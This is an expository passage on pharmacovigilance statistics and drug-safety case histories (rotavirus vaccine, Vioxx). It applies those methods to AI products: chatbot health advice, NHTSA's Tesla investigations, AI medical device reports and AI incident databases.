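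The three-report minimum is a crude defence, since it ignores a pair with two reports and fully counts a pair with three. Bayesian methods make the adjustment gradual. They start from the assumption that most drugs have nothing to do with most reactions, so the true ratio for any pair is probably near 1. The adjustment, called shrinkage, moves each observed ratio toward 1, and does so more strongly when there are fewer reports.

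One simple version adds half a report to both the observed number *O* and the expected number *E*:

shrunken ratio = (*O* + ½) / (*E* + ½)

The single report now has a score of 1.5/0.52, or 2.9, and the hundred reports have a score of 100.5/25.5, or 3.9. The hundred reports now rank above the single report, though their score has hardly changed.

The half is less arbitrary than it looks, because it can be read as the strength of a belief, held before seeing the reports, that the true ratio is near 1. Suppose the true ratio varies between pairs according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with a mean of 1, and the number of reports varies randomly around the true ratio times *E*. Bayes' theorem then gives an updated average for the ratio of (*O* + *k*)/(*E* + *k*), where *k* is the strength of that prior belief. Setting *k* to one half gives the formula above.

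Two methods based on this idea are widely used. The World Health Organization's centre in Uppsala uses the information component (IC), which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. An IC of 0 means that reports are as frequent as expected, 1 means twice as frequent and 2 means four times. The centre looks for pairs whose 95% interval lies entirely above 0. The FDA's main method produces the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) describe in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. The method estimates the starting distribution from the whole database, so the reports determine how much to shrink the ratio. A common threshold is a 90% interval with a lower end of 2 or higher.

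In the chatbot example, 12 reports against an expected 5.3 give a ratio of 2.25, which is lower than the PRR because the expected number is based on all 2,400 reports, including those about the new version. Adding one half to both numbers reduces the ratio to 2.14, an IC of 1.1. The lower limit is just above 0, so the IC rule would flag the complaint. The EBGM rule almost certainly would not, because the interval starts at about 1.3. The same 12 reports would therefore be flagged in Uppsala but almost certainly not in Washington, more because of the thresholds than the mathematics.

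Shrinkage also delays the detection of real harms, because a new harm starts with few reports and the method keeps its score low until more people have suffered it. It still leaves some false alarms in a search through thousands of pairs. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan's database, still uses the three criteria of 2001 but adds a correction for the number of comparisons. Repeating the search every month creates more chances for false alarms, so statisticians developed sequential tests.

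### Masking and publicity

Complaints about a fault in other products can hide the same fault in a new one, an effect called masking. Suppose one of the older chatbots had been notorious for telling people to wait and had drawn 80 more complaints about it. The older versions' share would rise to 100 in 2,080, or 4.8%, and the new version's PRR would drop from 3.0 to 0.6, although it would be as dangerous as before. Unrelated complaints about the same product can have a similar effect. If 1,200 people instead complained about an unpopular redesign of the new version, its emergency complaints would be 12 in 1,600 and its PRR would be 0.75.

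Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, measured masking in 20.7 million American reports. They were looking for drugs that cause osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, in places other than the jaw. A small group of drugs dominated the reports of this condition. As a control, the researchers also examined 34 drugs with no plausible way of causing it, such as antihistamines and statins. These should have had odds ratios of about 1, but their median was 0.16. When the researchers removed the reports about the dominant drugs, the other estimates rose about 2.35-fold, so a low ratio does not prove that a drug is safe.

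One of the dominant drugs was tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV medicine at the centre of mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney injuries. Its odds ratio for osteonecrosis was 157.9, with a 95% interval of 153.4 to 162.6, but lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. Among reports from health professionals alone, the odds ratio was 6.33. It was 6.24 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's, both of which had received fewer reports encouraged by lawyers. The narrow interval around 157.9 does not make the estimate reliable, because it accounts for chance but not for why people reported.

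Publicity makes people more likely to report one kind of harm from one product, and the ratio can't correct for this. The reports may still be true, since someone who contacts a law firm after seeing an advertisement may well have osteonecrosis. The effect can also spread to similar products. After cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, left the market because it caused muscle breakdown, reports of muscle breakdown also rose for other statins.

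To check for the effect of publicity, analysts usually follow the ratio over time to see whether it rose before or after the news, and separate reports by who sent them. Cutroneo and colleagues add that recent studies give publicity less weight in signal detection than earlier studies did. That may not hold for chatbots, because screenshots of their failures spread and many users can complain on the same day.

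### Missed harms and false alarms

To measure how well screening works, researchers need a list of right answers. Khouri and colleagues used 165 pairs of a drug and a harm that it is known to cause, and 234 pairs with no known link. The harms were heart attacks, gastrointestinal bleeding, and acute injury to the liver or kidneys. They ran the screens on the World Health Organization's database, which by the end of 2019 held more than 21 million reports:

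| Method | Known harms flagged | Known harms missed | False alarms among unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting odds ratio | 64.3% | 35.7% | 7.3% |
| Information component | 63.6% | 36.4% | 6.8% |

The odds ratio, the simpler method, did as well as the Bayesian one. A false-alarm rate of 7% would be a bigger problem in an ordinary search than in this test, because real harms made up two-fifths of the test list and are a far smaller share of the pairs in an ordinary search. If one pair in a hundred were real, then out of 10,000 pairs the odds ratio would flag about 64 of the 100 real harms and some 720 of the others, so only about one flag in twelve would be right.

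Seemingly minor choices in the analysis changed the results considerably. Including drugs that the patient was taking but the reporter didn't suspect cut the share of missed harms to 24.2% but raised false alarms to 37.6%. Counting only cases from a drug's first five years on the market raised missed harms to 60% and cut false alarms to 3.4%. Khouri and colleagues tried seven such variations, and for almost 60% of the pairs, some variations raised a flag and others did not. Anyone who wants a particular answer can probably find an analysis that gives it. However, the number of variations that raised a flag was a good guide to whether the harm was real, with a median of five out of seven for the true pairs and zero for the false ones.

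Known harms are also an easy test because doctors are quicker to report a reaction they have read about. Harpaz and colleagues set a harder test by taking 62 side effects that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013 and running EBGM on the reports available in earlier years. They measured how often EBGM ranked a real side effect above an unrelated drug-reaction pair, so guessing would score 0.5. EBGM scored 0.81 with data up to the autumn of 2013 and 0.70 with data up to the end of 2007. The lower score is well above guessing but a weak basis for a warning. At the end of 2007, the typical real side effect had only 11 reports, compared with 9 for the typical unrelated pair.

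A regulator cares most about whether the screen finds side effects sooner than its staff do. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) examined 405 important side effects that European regulators had added to product information between 2003 and 2007. A PRR screen would have flagged 217 of them (53.6%) before the ordinary methods did, by 2.45 years on average. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109 during the study period. Staff would have had to investigate 1,561 flags, about seven for each side effect caught early. That work seems worthwhile for two years' warning of a serious harm, provided that the agency keeps its other methods to catch the nearly half of side effects that the screen finds late or misses.

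### The rotavirus vaccine of 1998 and 1999

The best-known success of vaccine reporting involved an ordinary number of reports. RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children, went on sale in the United States after its approval on August 31, 1998. In trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance, but the makers listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect, and health officials watched for it in VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system.

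By July 7, 1999, ten months after the rotavirus vaccine was approved, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares these reports with the background rate. Before the vaccine, 51 in every 100,000 infants were hospitalised with the condition each year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and counting one week after each dose gives nearly 29,000 years of infant life, in which about 15 cases would occur by chance. Of the reported infants vaccinated before June, 11 had fallen ill within a week of a dose, fewer than expected.

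CDC still took the reports seriously. VAERS misses many cases, so more than 11 infants had probably fallen ill. The timing was also suspicious. Thirteen of the 15 infants had fallen ill after the first of the three doses, and 12 within a week of a dose. Coincidental cases would have been spread more evenly. Officials telephoned the doctors and parents for details. X-rays had confirmed all 15 cases.

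Investigators then looked at records that did not depend on anyone choosing to report a case. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, based on one infant, against 45 among unvaccinated infants. In Minnesota it was 292, based on three infants. Either result could have been due to chance. But the voluntary reports and both studies, though each weak evidence, all suggested a risk, and a delay would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. In July CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November while it investigated.

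CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that the risk of intussusception in the two weeks after the first dose was 20 to 30 times the normal risk. The vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, which is why trials with about 10,000 vaccinated infants had produced only a hint of the problem. In October the government's advisers withdrew their recommendation and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market.

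A statistical screen could have detected the problem sooner. When researchers later applied Bayesian screening to the VAERS reports in the order they arrived, the screen flagged the vaccine in February 1999, after only four reports of intussusception. The researchers already knew what to look for, and nobody could have known in February how many other combinations of vaccine and event the screen would flag by chance. Even so, a flag would have given CDC a reason to start its checks five months earlier.

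The final figure could not have come from the reports. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) matched them against cases from the two investigations and estimated that VAERS had eventually received 47% of the cases in the areas and months that all three sources covered. The share on file in July must have been much lower, since nearly all of the increase to 112 reports by the end of the year came after the announcement. Here publicity brought in real cases that doctors had not reported before.

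Intussusception was unusually well suited to detection from reports because it is rare, is visible on an X-ray, and occurred within days of a dose whose date was in the infant's records. Cutroneo and colleagues regard reports as the best source for rare, serious events that drugs often cause, but prefer health records for common events such as heart attacks. The World Health Organization's database at first held very few reports of heart attacks in people taking the painkiller rofecoxib.

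## What drug reports missed, and the turn to active surveillance after 2004

Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Merck withdrew it on September 30, 2004, because of clinical trial results. That day the company's head of research, Peter Kim, told analysts that the worldwide reporting system "has not turned up anything that was of concern to us" (Pink Sheet, *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx*, 2004).

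In the trial, Merck randomly assigned 2,586 patients to rofecoxib or a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Merck's briefing for the FDA's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), reports preliminary results in which 45 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious event caused by a clot, compared with 25 of 1,299 on the placebo. After adjusting for time in treatment, the rate was about twice as high on rofecoxib. The two groups began to differ only after 18 months.

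### Why the reports showed so little

About one in 50 men aged 65 to 74 has a heart attack each year, according to a figure quoted in HealthDay's *FDA Whistleblower Warns of Cox-2 Risks* (2005). A doctor with 50 such patients would expect about one heart attack a year among them. If they all took a drug that doubled the risk, there would be about two, and the doctor would probably attribute the second to age, smoking or bad luck.

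Merck's briefing shows how few cases doctors reported. Health professionals worldwide sent in 3.5 reports of coronary heart disease per 100,000 patient-years of rofecoxib use, compared with an American background rate of 640 to 1,100 cases per 100,000 patient-years. Even if the drug had been harmless, its users would have had roughly 180 to 310 cases for each one reported. The reports were equally compatible with a harmless drug and one that tripled the risk.

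Merck had an interest in arguing that nobody could have learned anything from the reports, but FDA officials agreed. Jenkins and Seligman (2005) wrote in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* that small increases in common events are "impossible to detect" from voluntary reports. For the same reason, they did not accept decades of sales of older painkillers such as ibuprofen as evidence that those drugs were safe for the heart.

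Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reran the statistical screen on the World Health Organization's reports, using the FDA's method and its usual threshold. The screen flagged heart attacks only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk became public. The search used a narrow set of medical terms, so it may have missed earlier reports filed under other terms. The threshold was also badly suited to this harm. It requires the lower end of the interval to reach 2, which rarely happens for a drug that doubles the risk unless something else inflates the reports.

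*Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* found that heart attacks appeared in American reports about rofecoxib almost 18 times as often as expected, far more than the doubling in the trial. Physicians filed most of the early reports, but after a trial first linked the drug to heart attacks in 2000, their reports stayed level while lawyers' reports grew substantially. As with the HIV drug tenofovir, lawyers who already knew about the danger helped inflate the ratio.

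### What trials and medical records showed, and when

The 2000 trial, known as VIGOR, compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. The trial had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left patients without pain relief, so the difference could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

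That explanation was weak even then. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the trials in the order they became available. By the end of 2000, they included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times that on the comparison treatments (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Naproxen appeared to reduce heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR result. The paper concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

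The FDA was slower to reach a conclusion. Sandra Kweder, an official in its drug approval office, told the Senate in November 2004 that the agency had added the VIGOR findings to the label in April 2002 and had looked to placebo-controlled trials for an answer. The trials gave mixed results, and two long ones in patients with early Alzheimer's disease found no significant difference in heart attacks and strokes between the drug and placebo. The FDA therefore had real grounds for doubt, but millions of people kept taking the drug while the question remained open.

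Meanwhile, David Graham, an FDA scientist, had turned to the records of Kaiser Permanente, which had also helped in the rotavirus investigation. His study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among members who had taken this type of painkiller between 1999 and 2001. It matched each case with four similar members who had not fallen ill and compared the drugs they were taking. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high on rofecoxib as on celecoxib, its main competitor, and 3.58 times as high on large doses of rofecoxib. The records ended with 2001, but the study took nearly three years, and Graham first presented the results in August 2004.

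David Graham told the Senate that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death in the United States (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). This range assumes that ordinary users faced the same added risk as patients in Merck's trials. A lower estimate from his team was nearly 28,000, almost three times the usual estimate of the number of children harmed by thalidomide worldwide.

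### Why thalidomide was easier to detect

Thalidomide's birth defects were visually striking and, according to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, "almost unheard of". Their timing was also informative. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* reports that cases appeared seven to eight months after the drug went on sale in each country. In Canada, for example, sales began in April 1961 and cases in December.

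Reports work best for harms that are distinctive and have a low background rate. Suppose a drug harms 1,000 of its million users in a year. If only ten users would have had the same illness anyway, the total is 1,010 cases, about 100 times the usual number, and no plausible change in reporting habits could explain such an increase. If 10,000 would have had it anyway, the total is 11,000, a rise of just 10%. Reports would also rise by 10% if the share of cases that doctors report went from 5% to 5.5%. Nobody knows that share precisely enough to rule this out, so a 10% rise in reports can't show that the drug is causing harm.

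Valdecoxib, a drug of the same type as rofecoxib that Pfizer sold as Bextra, is a good test of the rule. It also raised the risk of heart attacks, and it could cause rare reactions in which the skin blisters and peels away. The reports did not reveal the heart risk. They did show that the skin reactions were apparently more frequent with valdecoxib than with similar painkillers, and by April 2005 the FDA had received seven reports of deaths. Jenkins and Seligman recommended that the FDA ask Pfizer to withdraw the drug because it had no proven advantage that would justify this additional danger.

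### How much goes unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second way of finding cases. They might follow every patient on a ward, record each drug reaction, and then check which ones reached the reporting system. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so one report could represent anywhere from five or six reactions to 50.

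There was some evidence that doctors in general practice were more likely to report serious reactions than minor ones such as rashes and headaches. A median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, though, the median for serious reactions was also 95%. Studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug found that a median of 85% went unreported.

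Even dramatic reactions go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, one of the skin reactions associated with valdecoxib. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Low reporting does not necessarily hide a distinctive harm, because 4% of 674 is about 27 reports, and several reports about the same new drug would be hard to overlook.

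*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between underreporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Better training may therefore help, but it would probably have done little to increase reports about rofecoxib, because doctors don't report a drug they don't suspect.

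### Looking without waiting for reports

Active surveillance means looking for harm in the records of everyone exposed to a product, without waiting for reports. The FDA created its Sentinel System for this purpose in 2008. By 2016, Sentinel covered medical and pharmacy records for 178 million members of American health plans. The insurers keep their members' data and run the FDA's analyses themselves, so the agency does not need a central copy of the records.

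Insurance records suit this work because pharmacies and hospitals both bill the insurer. A pharmacy's bill shows which drug a patient received and when, and a hospital's bill shows the diagnosis and the date of treatment. An analyst can link the two through the patient's membership number, add up the time that all patients spent on the drug, and count the heart attacks during that time. Dividing the count by the total time gives a rate, which the analyst then compares with the rate among the same patients when they were not taking the drug, or among similar patients taking a different one.

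Patadia and colleagues tried this with rofecoxib in European records covering 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, the heart attack rate during rofecoxib use was 4.5 times the rate without it, about four years before the WHO reports crossed the threshold. The early figure was probably too high, since it later settled at around 2 and the method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. Obtaining the data would have added a delay of six months to a year, which would still have left about three years to act.

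In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used British general practice records to study 3,218 rofecoxib patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure. In one analysis, they compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. A person's sex and genes are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference. This analysis found an 83% higher risk with rofecoxib and would have detected the problem two years after the drug's launch. Over 80 million people took rofecoxib worldwide, so a warning then could have spared many of them.

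When the researchers instead compared these patients with other rofecoxib users, the increase was only 18%, and detection took three years. The larger figure may be inflated, because all the patients started rofecoxib at some point before their event, so they were more likely to be taking it in the later period. Records can therefore reveal a problem without settling how large it is. In 2005 the FDA's advisers generally agreed that, except possibly for high-dose rofecoxib, the record studies available then could not settle whether rofecoxib and similar drugs carried a modestly higher risk than older painkillers.

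Reports are still needed alongside medical records. A 2026 review, *Evaluation of adverse drug reactions in cancer-related settings using diverse real-world data*, notes that reports can reveal unexpected reactions that are too rare to study in medical records. The European network covered 30 million people but recorded only about 5,600 patient-years of rofecoxib use in 2000, so a reaction that struck one user in 10,000 each year would probably not have appeared at all. Analysts also have to decide which diagnosis to look for in the records, and a few unusual reports can suggest one.

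### A linked record for a chatbot

The equivalent for a chatbot that gives health advice would link each person's conversation, including its date and the model version, to their later medical records. It would have to include people who never complained and a comparison group, such as people with the same symptoms who used an earlier version or no chatbot. For the Swiss patient with double vision, the linked records would show a reassuring answer followed by an ambulance and a diagnosis.

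Such records seldom exist because different organisations hold the two parts. The company can analyse its own chat logs, but a log usually ends before anyone knows the diagnosis. The hospital has the diagnosis but no record of what the patient read in the chat, unless a doctor asks and writes it down. Researchers in Denmark have nevertheless looked for chatbot harm in patient records. Nobody bills an insurer for a conversation with a chatbot, so no membership number links the chat to the hospital record. Some users are asking on behalf of a parent or a child, so the patient is someone else. Joining the records would also require permission to combine two very private kinds of information.

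Even with permission, exposure would be harder to define than for a drug. Every 25 mg tablet of rofecoxib is the same, but a chatbot can give two people different answers to the same question, and someone has to judge which answers were bad. A hospital or insurer that offers patients its own chatbot is best placed to do this because it can hold both the conversations and the diagnoses, but it would learn only about its own patients.

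Without linked records, late treatment caused by a chatbot's bad advice is hard to detect from user reports, because treatment is often late anyway. Heart attacks caused by rofecoxib were hard to detect for the same reason, while the birth defects caused by thalidomide were rare enough to stand out. A drug report can't show the cause directly, since a heart attack looks the same whether or not rofecoxib caused it. But a complaint about a chatbot can include the mistake itself, such as a transcript in which the chatbot tells someone with crushing chest pain to wait until Monday. A doctor can recognise that advice as dangerous without knowing how many people delay treatment anyway.

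## The first reports about AI products, 2016 to 2024

American car owners could complain to a regulator about AI before anyone designed a reporting scheme for AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, takes complaints about any suspected fault in a car. When manufacturers began selling software that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, owners complained about it on the same form they used for seat belts. NHTSA also investigates individual crashes, and since 2016 it has opened nearly 50 special investigations of crashes involving Teslas and driver-assistance software, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

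### Phantom braking

In November 2021, owners of recent Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars began to complain more often that, with driver assistance on, their cars braked suddenly on highways with nothing in front of them. Owners called this phantom braking. NHTSA opened an investigation on February 16, 2022. Its opening report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints over nine months among an estimated 416,000 cars, and no crashes.

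That is fewer than one complaint per thousand cars, but most drivers who complained did so to Tesla. NHTSA's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents in Tesla's records, or about 22 for each complaint to NHTSA. It also raises the number of cars to 695,000. A regulator that looked only at its own files would have badly underestimated how often the cars braked unexpectedly.

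The complaints were detailed enough to suggest a cause. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. In mid-2021 Tesla had stopped using radar and begun to rely on cameras alone. NHTSA found that the timing of some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched this change.

The number of complaints was a worse guide to whether the problem was growing. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, but in a letter to the company on May 4, NHTSA (2022) counted 758 complaints, more than twice the February figure. The updates may have worked only in part. But NHTSA observed that the complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of its own investigation and news coverage. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Most of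 the cars were presumably still on the road, so the software had probably improved, although some owners may have got used to the braking or given up complaining.

NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, more than four years after opening it, and required nothing of Tesla. It had found no collisions. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and drivers had usually overridden the braking by pressing the accelerator. The agency judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, but said that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed. The owners were right that the software was misbehaving, but their complaints could not establish that the misbehaviour was dangerous.

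### The crashes that owners did not report

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating a much more dangerous problem, crashes of Teslas that were using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD is a more capable system but still requires an attentive driver. This investigation began with reports that manufacturers must file about crashes involving such systems, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Electrek reported that by March 2026 it covered nine crashes, one of which had killed a pedestrian. NHTSA then moved the case to a more serious stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists no owners' complaints behind that decision.

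NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, suggests that the drivers may have been unaware that the conditions had impaired the system, so they may not have known there was anything to report. Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, but they can't feel a camera failing to see through glare. In the formula for expected reports, the chance of noticing, *n*, was high for the unnecessary braking and close to zero for the camera failure that killed someone.

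In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla how many miles its cars have driven each month in each mode, including manual driving. NHTSA could use these figures to calculate crashes per million miles with FSD on and off, a comparison it could not make from complaints alone, however many it received. The comparison would still need care, since drivers may switch FSD off in bad weather.

Mandatory crash reports may be incomplete as well. By March 2026, NHTSA was also looking into how Tesla reports crashes, according to Electrek. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation as evidence of dangerous gaps in the agency's collection of safety data on autonomous vehicles.

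Complaints and crash reports worked well together in a third investigation, into FSD running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 44 of them from complaints and the rest from crash reports and news stories. Several had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. The location showed engineers where to look, as the shadows and the loss of radar had for phantom braking. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection.

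NHTSA's main recent cases on Tesla's driving software differ widely in the evidence behind them:

| Subject | Opened | What prompted it | Cars | Cases | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom braking | February 2022 | Owners' complaints | 695,000 | 1,182 complaints to NHTSA, no crashes | Closed June 2026 |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Compulsory crash reports | 2.4 million at opening | 9 crashes, 1 death | Upgraded March 2026, more data requested in July |
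| FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | Complaints, crash reports and news | 2.9 million | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes | Still open in March 2026 |
| Driverless taxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | A petition with three social media videos | About 1,000 | 4 incidents, no crashes | Decision on whether to investigate due in January 2027 |

The taxi petition described in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) shows that a review can start with little evidence, but confirming a cause takes far more. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a separate petition, which alleged that an electronic flaw caused sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. The agency found no evidence that the alleged flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed, according to *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026).

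First accounts of a single crash can mislead too. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, and early reports said that driver assistance had been on. The following month federal investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Investigators could correct the story because a car records what its driver and its software did. A catalogue based on the first day's news would have kept the error until someone updated the entry.

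### AI medical devices in the FDA's database

Medical devices also had a reporting system before they had AI. The reports that manufacturers must send to the FDA go into a public database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 filed between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of them, so most of the devices had no reports. These devices may have worked well, hospitals may hardly have used them, or nobody may have recognised their errors.

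The third possibility is serious because the forms are for reporting an event, such as a death, an injury or a malfunction. That suits a pump that cracks or a battery that catches fire, but Babic and colleagues point out that AI software can instead become less accurate when the patients or the data change. Suppose a program that looks for tumours misses one in twenty with a hospital's old scanner and one in ten with its new one. Nothing has broken, and the program always missed some tumours, so no single miss looks like a malfunction. The fault is visible only in the rate, and the form has no place for a rate. A chatbot's bad health advice would be just as awkward to describe on the form.

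*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, when few hospitals could have had much experience to report.

The 2026 Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* examined reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury before the manufacturer added AI to the system in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. The increase is worth investigating, but the reports do not establish that the AI was responsible. Surgeons may have used the system more often after the change, and the FDA's database, MAUDE, does not record how many operations went well.

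### How a news story becomes an incident

Most AI products have no regulator with a complaint form. The AI Incident Database, which the researcher Sean McGregor began building in 2018, relies mainly on news stories instead. Anyone can submit a story, and an editor decides whether it describes harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. If it does, the editor adds it as a report under the existing incident, or creates a new incident if the database doesn't already contain the event.

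One entry in the database covers a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. It includes one story with a headline about 54 workers needing treatment and another with a headline about 24 going to hospital. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), the database held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports in October 2024, an average of between four and five reports per incident.

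AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), another collection, also has human editors and takes submissions from the public, but it includes controversies as well as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that follows reputable news media and groups the articles about each event. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, while AIAAIC also accepts potential harm. The OECD monitor lists hazards separately. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who ignores it, AIAAIC might therefore list an incident and the OECD a hazard, so their totals are not comparable.

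Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 brought more than all of 2024. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in incidents. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving all three combined. Reports of malicious use of AI, especially for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022.

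### Why news counts cannot give a failure rate

Some of this growth must be real, since far more people use AI than in 2022 and realistic fake video has become easy to make. But Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny. He added that journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of that coverage to the database.

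A failure therefore has to pass through several more steps than it would in a complaints system. Somebody has to notice it and tell a journalist, the journalist has to find it interesting, and somebody has to send the story to the database. Each step favours certain failures, such as a fake video of a celebrity, which is easy to explain and illustrate. A newspaper would have been unlikely to cover the Swiss patient who spent a day at home with a warning sign of stroke. His case reached the medical literature only because his doctors wrote about it.

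Newspaper editors also lose interest in a failure as it is repeated, whereas a drug regulator treats each new report of the same reaction as more evidence that the drug causes it. An editor no longer considers it news when a fiftieth chatbot invents a court case, so common failures can disappear from the count. A fall in the number of incidents may mean only that journalists have stopped covering them. This makes it hard to interpret Booth's finding that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

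The number of recorded incidents also depends on the labour available to the database. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors and credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors come next with 156, so the number of incidents recorded would probably fall if Atherton took a long break.

Even with perfect coverage, it would be unclear what to count as one incident. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. One estimate put the rate at 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which could be counted as a single incident or as about 160,000 a day. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures among the field's open problems. The AI Incident Database has a category of "variants" for events that resemble an earlier incident in their cause, harm and system, but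 it includes only the variants that somebody submitted.

Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Large developers appear most often, as their market share would predict, and more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. A victim of a deepfake scam can usually name the social network that carried the video but not the program that made it. Disproportionality analysis would not make the comparison reliable, because journalists choose stories about different companies in different ways.

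One well-documented entry proves that a failure is possible. That is often all a tester needs to know before trying to reproduce it on another system, whether the failure occurs once in a thousand uses or once in a million.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including the press, security advisories and court records. They included an event only if they could retrieve a source and quote a passage that supported it, and they excluded 52 leads that failed this test. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would independently agree.

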